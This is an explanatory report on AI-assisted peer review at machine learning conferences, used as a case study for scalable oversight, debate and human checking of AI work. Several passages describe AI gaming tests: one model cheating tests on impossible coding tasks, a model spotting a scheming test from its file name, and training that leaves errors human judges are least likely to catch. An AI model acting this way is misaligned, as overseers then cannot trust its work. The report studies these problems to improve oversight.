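# AI-Assisted Peer Review as a Test of Human Oversight of Expert Work

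## How machine learning papers are reviewed, and why this resembles overseeing AI

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. The leading venues in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), are a few annual conferences, including the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Researchers submit complete papers to these conferences, and an acceptance often carries as much prestige as a journal article. Hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat acceptance as evidence that the work is good.

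Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, can now read such a paper and write a plausible review of it. Some venues openly commission reviews from them, and many human reviewers consult them, with or without permission. The people who run and staff these conferences therefore have to decide how far to trust an AI's judgment of technical work they have little time to check, and their decisions affect which research gets published. AI safety specialists worry about a more general form of this problem, and peer review lets them observe how people handle it outside the laboratory.

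### One paper's way through ICML 2026

Suppose a paper entered the main track of ICML 2026. Its authors uploaded it by January 28 and nominated a qualified person to review other people's papers in return, following rules that the program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, set out in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. Meanwhile, prospective reviewers "bid" on the abstracts they felt able to judge, and the organisers used the bids to help match papers with reviewers. An area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviewers and recommends acceptance or rejection, then checked that four qualified reviewers were assigned to the paper.

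The reviewers had four weeks, until March 12. ICML asked them each for a summary, a written assessment of strengths and weaknesses, and a few questions for the authors. They also gave scores from 1 to 4 for soundness (whether the proofs and experiments support the claims), presentation, significance and originality, and an overall recommendation from 1 ("strong reject") to 6 ("strong accept").

Reviewers also stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Only those who chose 5 affirmed that they had checked the mathematics and other details carefully. The descriptions of levels 1, 2 and 3 all include the sentence "Math/other details were not carefully checked." ICML thus expected to use reviews by people who had not verified the technical core of the paper. It also did not require reviewers to read beyond the main body, and machine learning authors commonly put their full proofs in an appendix.

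From March 24, the authors could post a rebuttal. Each reviewer could follow up once, and the authors could reply once more, with every message limited to 5,000 characters. Reviewers had to acknowledge the rebuttal, revise their scores if it had persuaded them, and write a final justification. They also discussed the paper with one another and with the area chair in messages the authors could not see.

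By April 13, the area chair wrote a meta-review, a short statement of the reasons for accepting or rejecting the paper. ICML asked area chairs to read the reviews and discussions carefully and to base their recommendation on the content of the reviews, not just on the average score. Their own reading of the paper could also inform the recommendation. A senior area chair supervised the recommendation, the program chairs made the final decision, and the authors were told on April 30.

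### The growth in submissions

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors and accepted 26.6% of the submissions. The conference had 17,886 reviewers, 1,728 area chairs and 251 senior area chairs. Each area chair therefore had about 14 papers on average. At the main track's average of 3.8 reviews per paper, that meant more than 50 reviews to read and weigh, plus the rebuttals and discussions. Submissions had nearly quadrupled from 6,538 three years earlier.

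ICLR has grown faster still. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) counted 4,833 reviewed papers for the 2023 conference and 40,458 for the 2027 one, whose reviewing began in autumn 2026. The number rose 115% between the 2026 and 2027 conferences alone. By early November, reviewers had written 125,048 reviews, or 188 working years of effort if each took three hours. Each paper received about three reviews, down from roughly four in the years before.

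Conferences can recruit more people, but the supply of experienced ones does not keep pace. Submissions to ICLR rose by 68% between the 2025 and 2026 conferences, from 11,603 to 19,525, while its pool of reviewers grew by 18%, although it doubled the number of area chairs to 1,634. The chairs of ICLR 2027 attribute the shortage to newcomers greatly outnumbering experts in the field, which may leave too few people able to spot a common mistake in experimental design or tell whether a finding is new. They add that much of the growth came before AI tools could contribute seriously to research, although these tools now let people produce something that looks like a paper without understanding its claims. It is unclear how much of the latest increase comes from AI-written papers, and Arbuzov and colleagues say their data do not test that explanation.

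### Work that is hard to verify

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided, often by using AI to help them. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue about an answer until a person can settle the dispute by judging one decisive step. Whether people need such methods depends on the kind of work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, offer a useful classification in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which is about plans to let AI agents do research on the safety of later AI systems.

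Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum. *Crisp tasks*, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. *Fuzzy tasks* lack such criteria, so reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could define precisely what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but anyone can tell whether there is a bus in it. They are concerned about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium for light waves, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence.

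A conference could cancel out most random error by adding reviewers and averaging their opinions, but this doesn't work for systematic error. If experts tend to err in the same direction, adding more of them only makes the wrong answer look better supported.

*Hard-to-verify work* is a slightly wider category that covers any work with no agreed, easy test of whether it is right or good, and which even experts may misjudge. An example is a forty-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which could in principle be checked definitively but which hardly anyone has the time to check.

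A computer-checked proof lies at the opposite end. Its author writes every step in a formal language, and a program tests whether each step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the proof, no matter who or what wrote it, the theorem holds, and even a reader who cannot follow the proof can rely on the result. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, but that is usually much less work than checking the argument.

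Nothing comparable exists for most of what a machine learning paper contains. Suppose a paper proposes a new way of training a model and shows that it beats three older methods on four datasets. A program can recompute the averages in the results table, but it cannot determine whether four datasets are enough, whether the authors tuned the older methods as thoroughly as their own, or whether the advantage would hold for a model a hundred times larger. Whether the method is new depends on which earlier papers one considers close to it, and ICML counts an original combination of existing ideas as a form of novelty. The method's significance is even harder to judge.

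The ICLR chairs write that correctness is mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work, while significance is entirely subjective and rests on a research community's collective taste. Calling significance entirely subjective seems too strong. ICML describes a paper that deserves a "weak accept" as one that others are likely to build on, and that prediction can turn out right or wrong. The ICLR chairs themselves observe that the true impact of research often becomes visible only after years. Part of the question of significance therefore has an answer, but the area chair must decide long before it is known.

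A single review mixes factual checking with judgments of value. A reviewer who notices a wrong sign in an equation may complain two lines later that the problem is uninteresting, and both complaints feed into one overall recommendation. ICML's top mark requires a paper to be technically flawless and have exceptional impact. In *Position*, Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026) recommend peer review as a test-bed for AI partly because of this mixture.

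The mixture also makes general statements about "AI reviewers" hard to interpret, because an LLM might do well on one part and badly on the other. In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder, a NeurIPS area chair, thinks that LLMs now assess soundness better than the average review does, but that no increase in their capabilities would remove the danger of a whole field adapting to the taste of a few models. The claim about soundness is an impression from experience, and Wilder asks for proper evaluations of it. At least one journal also limits AI reviews to soundness. Since July 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has given every submission one such review alongside the usual human reviews.

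### Who oversees whom

Peer review with AI-generated reviews parallels scalable oversight. The paper is the work being judged, the AI review (a review generated by an AI system) is the AI's judgment of that work, and the overseer is the reviewer or area chair who has to decide whether to believe the review. If an AI review claims that the proof of a lemma silently assumes what it should prove, the overseer can accept the claim, reject it, or spend an hour checking the appendix. An area chair with 14 papers to handle cannot spend that hour often. ICML also forbade area chairs to use generative AI in their own work, so they could not use it to check such claims either.

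Area chairs were in a similar position before LLMs, since they have always relied largely on other people's expert opinions to make decisions. AI changes the source of some of those opinions. It can enter the process in three ways, which raise different questions about oversight.

*AI judges the paper and a person checks the AI.* The TMLR scheme works this way, as did a pilot at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which supplied clearly labelled AI reviews. This is the closest match to the problem safety researchers have in mind. The questions are whether people reject the AI's false alarms (reported flaws that are not in the paper) and whether they notice what it has missed.

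*A person judges the paper and AI checks the person's review.* At ICLR 2025, an LLM sent reviewers comments on their draft reviews, which they could revise or leave alone. Because the AI is checking the human, evidence from this arrangement bears more on whether AI help improves human judgment than on whether people can detect a mistaken AI. Some trials fit this arrangement only partly. In its 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigned reviewers to work unaided, to consult an LLM freely, or to consult it with structured guidance. Reviewers who can ask an LLM anything can use it to critique their draft or to produce the verdict itself.

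*A person passes off the AI's judgment as their own.* The first overseer, the reviewer, has stopped overseeing, and the second, the area chair, does not know it. An area chair who receives four reviews believes that four people have read the paper, when perhaps two have. Conferences have tried several remedies. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers who had broken rules on LLM use that they had agreed to. Breaking those rules did not always mean handing over the whole judgment. ICLR (2026) ran two detection programs over more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both programs had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. For the 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use an LLM to also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves,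 so that senior organisers can compare the two.

### Where the likeness is weak

Reviewers are mostly volunteers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, nearly always without pay. ICML, however, required anyone submitting four or more papers to serve in some role, could reject the papers of reviewers who neglected the job, and gave the best quarter of reviewers free registration. A company that wanted people to oversee an important AI system could go further and pay them, train them and give them a week for each item. These well-supported overseers might catch an AI's mistake that a tired reviewer would overlook. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to produce so much research that the people checking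 it will also have to hurry.

The second difference, by contrast, could make good results from peer review too encouraging about an AI that has been optimised against the people who check it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when training rewards research for looking correct to human judges, the errors that survive are the ones those judges are least likely to catch. This is one of several reasons they expect undetected errors to become more common. Developers train LLMs partly on human approval, but they did not train the models used in peer review specifically to win over ICML's area chairs, so an off-the-shelf LLM has had less opportunity to learn the area chairs' blind spots.

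Finally, people can often correct a wrong decision about a paper. ICML suggests that area chairs invite authors to revise promising rejected papers and submit them elsewhere, and the ICLR chairs mention junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that they are resubmitting after poor reviews. Resubmission takes months and adds to the next conference's load. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields later work exposes earlier errors, but they deny that safety research on advanced AI can count on this, since a company might rely on a mistaken assessment and deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. They also think later work is less effective at exposing errors in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. Machine learning is probably somewhere in the middle. Other researchers soon try to reuse a popular method and find out if it fails, but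 errors in an accepted paper that nobody builds on may go uncorrected indefinitely.

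## Is checking expert work easier than producing it?

People often judge work they could not have done themselves. If they can do this with research, a few people might supervise a great deal of AI research without being able to produce it. Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), defended this idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike applied it to academic research and cited machine learning peer review as part of the evidence.

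### The argument that oversight can scale

Leike also explained the argument in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. It has five steps.

1. AI systems will take on tasks whose results people cannot reliably evaluate unaided, because human judgment does not improve as AI does.
2. In most kinds of work, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.
3. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. An AI that points out possible flaws therefore lets people evaluate harder work than they could alone.
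4. People can judge these criticisms well enough to train the AI to make good ones.
5. With the help of that AI, people can train a more capable critic, which helps them evaluate harder work still, and so on.

Leike did not expect this process to continue indefinitely. It only had to go far enough for people to supervise AI that does useful alignment research, which could then help with the remaining problems.

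Leike used examples from many fields to argue that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe that there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Football spectators can see who is winning, and buyers can compare smartphones that they could never build. Leike estimated that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them. Leike considered this "incredibly high", given how much more effort went into writing than reviewing.

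That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, as physicists once were about the aether. Leike conceded that the review process was noisy, and claimed only that evaluation is easier than generation for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. But reviewers largely decide what gets in, so their success at judging this doesn't show whether they can recognise good research.

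The claim about confirming flaws is more convincing. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input and names the faulty line, a programmer can run the program and look. Confirming that a program has no flaws is much harder. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to a large logic puzzle, but there may be no short way to show that a puzzle has no solution. Accepting a paper as sound is more like showing that a puzzle has no solution. Leike acknowledged in the talk that a person can verify each bug an AI reports and still not learn about all the bugs.

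Leike also listed exceptions to the general principle. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture is easier than recognising the encrypted file as a picture. Where buyers cannot evaluate a product and governments regulate it lightly, poor-quality versions are often widespread. Leike's example was nutritional supplements, whose contents only a laboratory can check. A machine learning paper is like the smartphone in that a reader can easily tell whether its explanation is clear, but like the supplement in that a reader cannot easily tell whether it reports only the best three of twenty experiments.

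Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks people have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical science, but is less confident about conceptual research, which is tested mainly by other people thinking about it. He also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Scientists who trust a colleague's result rely partly on evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. This evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so the person judging its work has to rely more on the work itself. An area chair judging an AI review is in this position, whereas she may know a human reviewer's specialty and habits.

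### Criticising a criticism

The last step of Leike's argument requires people to judge criticisms of work that they could not judge directly. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggested why this might be possible. Writing a criticism is also a form of production, so if evaluation is easier than production, criticising a criticism should be easier than criticising the original work, and criticising that second criticism should be easier still. They compare this to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments instead of going through all the details. An area chair evaluates reviews in a similar way.

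They tested the idea on 32 graduates with five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese public examinations. Some participants just answered the questions. Others assessed two people's answers and reasoning, then gave their own answers. In a third condition, participants read two of these assessments and the original answers before responding. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% in the first condition to 83% in the second and 91% in the third, while the time per question stayed at about 15 minutes.

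The later participants could draw on more people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared the last group with a majority vote among five people answering separately, which takes about as much total effort. The vote reached 82% in mathematics, so most of the improvement came from pooling answers. On a set of visual puzzles, the criticism of criticisms beat the vote by 1.6 percentage points, or one question out of 64. Criticism did better than voting on all five sets, but usually not by much.

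The participants also judged AI models' answers to questions too hard for most participants. On difficult mathematics questions, people scored 44% alone, and the larger of two models scored 63%. People scored 69% after reading two of that model's answers, 70% after also reading its criticisms of them, and 66% with another layer of criticism. On an English test, people scored 34% alone, 67% with the answers, 64% with the criticisms, and 72% with the further layer. Seeing the AI's work clearly helped, but these figures do not show that each further layer makes judging easier.

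The choice of questions also favoured the method. Wen and colleagues removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, since these would not show differences between its answers. But a human overseer is needed most on the questions an AI always gets wrong.

When small AI models did all the judging themselves, they rarely found the right answer if both answers they were given were wrong. One model succeeded 1.1% of the time and another 13.6%, and the second model's rate fell to 2.7% after two more layers of criticism. Current models are far stronger, so these rates are out of date. But even a strong judge who reads two mistaken accounts has to set both aside and go back to the original problem, and judging criticisms was supposed to save that work.

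### Errors that survive checking

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why the errors that remain after people have checked may be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Their argument is compatible with checking usually being easier than producing.

Training an AI to win human approval can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose an AI makes obvious and subtle errors equally often, and human judges catch nine in ten of the obvious ones but only one in ten of the subtle ones. Training that penalises the errors the judges catch will remove most of the obvious errors and leave most of the subtle ones. The AI will then make fewer errors in total, but the judges will miss a larger share of them. A milder version may happen in peer review without any AI, since researchers whose paper is rejected can fix what the reviewers noticed, leave the rest, and submit it again.

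AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test of whether another model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test might detect the test from the file name and behave well as a result. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Experienced reviewers know where people tend to go wrong, but this knowledge may not apply to AI.

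Finally, AI systems that share training data, training methods or the same underlying model are likely to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each seem to show that a new model is safe. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, someone who counts them as independent evidence will be far too confident. An area chair could likewise put too much trust in three favourable reviews if all three reviewers had asked the same LLM whether the proof was correct.

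There is already evidence of AI producing misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 finding that, when given impossible coding tasks, its Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Their prediction is about harder tasks, so cheating that people caught can support it only indirectly.

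Leike anticipated part of the objection in the talk, agreeing that AI would have an incentive to make alignment proposals that look good to people but have fundamental flaws. Leike also called knowing when to trust an AI's help a core difficulty, but replied that the critic can be useful without finding every flaw, and that people can discard work they cannot evaluate rigorously. More generally, Leike argued that if alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, human researchers would already be in serious trouble, because anyone who solved the problem would be unable to convince the others.

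Bowkis and colleagues can answer that human science has managed because later work corrected many poor judgments, and that safety research cannot count on such correction. They also doubt that dividing a hard judgment into smaller parts, as most scalable oversight methods do, will solve the problem. Experts may still disagree about some of the parts, such as how relevant an experiment is, and no satisfactory method exists for combining many uncertain answers that depend on one another. They accept that the division would help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true.

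Both sides could be largely right. A reviewer might check a paper with a hundredth of the effort it took to write and still miss the same kind of error every time. For conferences, the more immediate concern is unfamiliar and shared mistakes.

### Non-experts, an AI and an answer key

Oversight of work that nobody can reliably check is hard to test. In 2021, Cotra proposed a way around this problem called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which an AI does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable results from the AI without expert help, and experts then mark the results. The non-experts stand for humanity supervising a more capable AI, except that the experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

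In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early, simplified test of human oversight. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering multiple-choice questions from two sets. The MMLU questions came largely from specialised examinations. The QuALITY questions were about stories of some 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

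| Who answered | Examination questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the AI thus scored about ten points higher than either could alone. However, the results for each task came from only four people, after Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person who had outperformed the AI unaided. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which real overseers could not. No experts took part, since answers were marked against answer keys and the expert scores came from earlier publications. Participants were also sometimes sure of wrong answers. When their combined vote on an examination question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

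A later reanalysis of the data made the result look less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that participants were less likely to answer an examination question correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the AI. The researchers suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI. This strategy can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone without anyone detecting an AI mistake. It becomes less useful as models learn the things that only people know now.

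Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. In one, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Reading arguments for both possible answers beforehand helped participants when the AI was wrong, but not overall. In the other, participants researched the AI's longer answers online, some with guidance from the AI and some without. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. This gives reason to doubt that a reviewer would catch an LLM's mistake by looking up a few of its claims.

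Recchia and colleagues also point to a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone did better than the people alone, the combination typically did worse than the AI. The experiments covered many kinds of task and used older AI systems, but their results are a reason not to assume that adding a human check improves a decision.

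### AI critics for summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether AI can help people find flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, they asked participants to list the flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Participants listed about 50% more flaws when they had eight AI-written criticisms to choose from. To check that participants were not just accepting bad suggestions, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries with a known flaw. Participants found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged about the same share of participants' criticisms valid with and without help (71% and 73%).

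This was a real improvement, although people with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The AI's criticisms were also less helpful than human ones at that time. Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that AI critics caught substantially more planted errors in computer code than paid human reviewers. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around fifty minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, partly on code in which people had hidden subtle bugs.

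They also gave human reviewers CriticGPT's list of problems, which they could shorten, edit or extend. The resulting reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They did contain fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. People improved the list mainly by deleting comments, which they did more often than adding new ones.

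CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem in such an answer, a second rater who saw the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters who saw no criticism. The figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. They suggest, however, that a specific criticism can reveal errors that a second human reading would miss.

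### What a second judge can add

How these reviewers behave matters because a second judge's value depends on which errors that judge can still find. If 100 papers each contain one serious flaw, an AI might catch 60 of the flaws, and a person reading independently might catch 30.

Suppose 100 papers contain 100 flaws in total, and an AI catches 60 of them while a person reading the same papers catches 30. If their misses are independent, the person finds 30% of the 60 flaws the AI caught and 30% of the 40 it missed. The person therefore adds 12 flaws to the AI's 60, so together they catch 72 and miss 28. But if the person finds only flaws that the AI also found, the person's review adds nothing to the total, and 40 flaws are still missed.

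| Arrangement | Flaws caught | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60 | 40 |
| AI and a person, independent misses | 72 | 28 |
| AI and a person who finds only what the AI found | 60 | 40 |
| Person who checks only the AI's list | at most 60 | at least 40 |

Now suppose the person only checks the AI's list and never reads the papers independently. The list contains 60 of the 100 real flaws. Someone who judges every item correctly will confirm all 60 but still miss the other 40, because they are not on the list. Someone who wrongly dismisses six of the real flaws will confirm 54 and miss 46.

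Checking the list can still protect authors from unfair accusations. If the AI also reports serious flaws in 20 sound papers and a person recognises 15 of these reports as false alarms, only five unfair accusations remain. Leike's argument works best here, because each accusation is a definite claim that a person can check. To find flaws the list omits, the person has to go back to the paper, which takes the time the list was meant to save.

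In practice people may do a little better, because a mistaken complaint about one equation can lead a reader to notice a real error in the next. They could also do worse if the list distracts them from the rest of the paper. It probably helps to read the paper before seeing the AI's opinion. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which people and AI worked together less well when the AI presented its answer first.

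How much a second AI helps depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the first. Suppose each catches 60 of the 100 flaws. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 16. If they miss the same 40, the second AI adds nothing. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about this kind of correlated error.

### Debate between AI systems

Debate might help with omissions, because a second AI has the job of exposing what the first has left out. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, and experimenters usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person using AI in practice often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer, which is much closer to consultancy than to debate. The same is true of an area chair who reads a single AI review.

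In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies in which the AI had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of these experiments used stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. This gave debate an advantage because a debater could quote the passage that exposed an opponent's false claim. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed this difference in access, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge without a debate, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that it could do worse. Reviewers can read the whole paper, but an area chair who has no time to open the appendix may be closer to the judge who cannot read the story.

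*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of human experiments, with 507 participants in total. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. Each participant chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

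Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but did not change significantly with a single AI adviser (51.3% to 48.8%). The improvement after debate is encouraging, but judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have produced 50%. Carro and colleagues got the best human result, 65.3%, by combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote. When they asked about a related statement that the debate had not covered, the increase in accuracy was not statistically significant.

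Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could have been chance. The debaters' ability relative to the judge also matters. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 study of four oversight games found that debate worked best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger.

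Conferences already have something like a debate when authors answer their reviewers. Authors know their own paper well and have an incentive to expose false alarms, but not to mention a flaw that all the reviewers missed. Rebuttals therefore tend to correct false alarms, as does a person checking an AI's list of flaws. An organiser who wanted to reduce omissions would need an opponent whose job was to argue against the paper.

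### Why known answers matter

All these experiments needed a way to tell when people were right. Multiple-choice questions have answer keys, and the people who hide a bug in a program know where it is. Leike said in the talk that a good test should use realistic tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate directly, yet the researchers must know the answers. Leike preferred to take real AI answers, introduce a flaw into some of them, and test whether people find it with and without help. An audience member objected that people or AI might learn to recognise the signs of tampering instead of the flaw. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs differed from the errors LLMs make naturally.

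Checking expert work also requires finding the actual error, not just reaching the correct verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier work tested whether judges could tell right solutions from wrong ones, and paid much less attention to whether they identified the error. It assembles solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with experts' notes on what was wrong. Some of the programming examples contain a mistaken argument for the correct conclusion that a solution is wrong. An area chair could similarly reject a flawed paper because an AI reviewer raised a false alarm. The decision would count as correct in the statistics, but the authors would receive useless advice, and the AI might make the same bad argument against a sound paper.

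Most judgments in peer review cannot be checked against a known correct answer. Researchers can plant an error in a proof and know that a good reviewer should object to it, but they cannot be certain that a good reviewer should call a paper insignificant. For research on oversight, Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for known answers: tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, and completed research whose results the AI has not yet seen. The first depends on the experts being right, and the second works only for questions that later research has settled.

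A small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) used actual review material instead. Four people examined an AI's criticism of a manuscript, while ChatGPT 5.1 examined four human reviews from ICLR, with a checklist of possible failures to guide them. A human area chair also took part. A trial this small can show whether the procedure is workable, but not how often people catch an AI's mistakes. A larger trial would still need someone to decide which criticisms were mistaken, and for many of them the only basis for deciding would be another expert's opinion.

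## How much human reviewers disagree about the same papers

NeurIPS has twice run a *consistency experiment*, in which two separate committees review the same papers. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. With this much disagreement, a second expert's opinion is a poor substitute for a known answer.

### The same papers before two committees

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They divided the reviewers into two groups at random, but split the area chairs by hand so that each group had the necessary expertise. Each group put all 170 papers through the full review process, with at least three reviewers and a separate author rebuttal for each paper. The conference accepted a paper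 if either group wanted to accept it.

Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They split on the other 43, or 25.9%. Few people who had thought about it beforehand were surprised. Lawrence had predicted 20%, Cortes 25%, and the median forecast in an online prediction poll was about 30%. The surprise came when people looked only at the accepted papers. The committees accepted 43 and 44 papers, so on average each rejected 49.5% of the other's choices.

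Some early estimates were higher, such as John Langford's figure of about 60% in *Communications of the ACM*. Commentators at the time used the acceptance rate of the whole conference, about 22%, whereas the two committees had accepted about 26% of the duplicated papers. The difference in acceptance rates could be chance, but the area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers were duplicates, and Cortes and Lawrence could not rule out that the chairs had slightly favoured them.

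The 2014 figure was also imprecise, because it depended on fewer than 50 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would have kept between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers. In 2021, when the conference was about five times bigger, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023). The committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, and each rejected on average 50.6% of the papers the other accepted.

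The two results are even closer when withdrawn papers are excluded. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out that authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers from both committees, so the committees could not disagree about these. Among the remaining 764, they disagreed about 26.6% and accepted 26.2%. The 2014 committees disagreed about 25.9% and also accepted 26.2%.

A smaller experiment outside machine learning found somewhat more agreement. In *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*, Bast (2018) reports that two 12-member committees each reviewed all 51 papers submitted to one track of the European Symposium on Algorithms. Bast matched the committees by gender, seniority, continent and topic. Each accepted 11 papers, and seven papers were accepted by both. In a later account, *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, Bast describes this level of agreement as probably an upper bound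 for computer science conferences. The research community was small and close-knit, both committees followed the same detailed procedure, and Bast made sure that members answered one another during discussion. With only 11 acceptances per committee, one more or one fewer shared choice would have changed the overlap by nine percentage points.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | ESA 2018 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
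| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 51 | 882 |
| Acceptances by each committee | 43 and 44 | 11 and 11 | 206 and 195 |
| Papers both committees accepted | 22 | 7 | 99 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 15.7% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 36.4% | 50.6% |

These experiments had limitations. In 2021, some authors put more effort into answering the committee they thought more likely to accept their paper, which could have made the two committees differ more. But researchers in other fields have also found weak agreement. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewing, which found an average reliability of 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They also cite a 1982 study in which researchers resubmitted 12 already published psychology articles to journals. The journals reviewed nine of them and rejected eight of those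 nine.

### A score as shared quality plus individual judgment

Program chairs have long known that some reviewers give higher scores than others, and they use statistical models to adjust for it. Cortes and Lawrence used one that divides each score into three parts:

*score = shared quality of the paper + the reviewer's usual offset + the reviewer's individual judgment of this paper*

The first part of the score is the same for everyone who reviews the paper. The second is the same for every paper a given reviewer scores, and is negative for a harsh reviewer. The third covers whatever is left, such as one reviewer's dislike of the method or failure to understand it. The model treats each part as a random draw from a bell curve, and the task is to estimate how much each varies.

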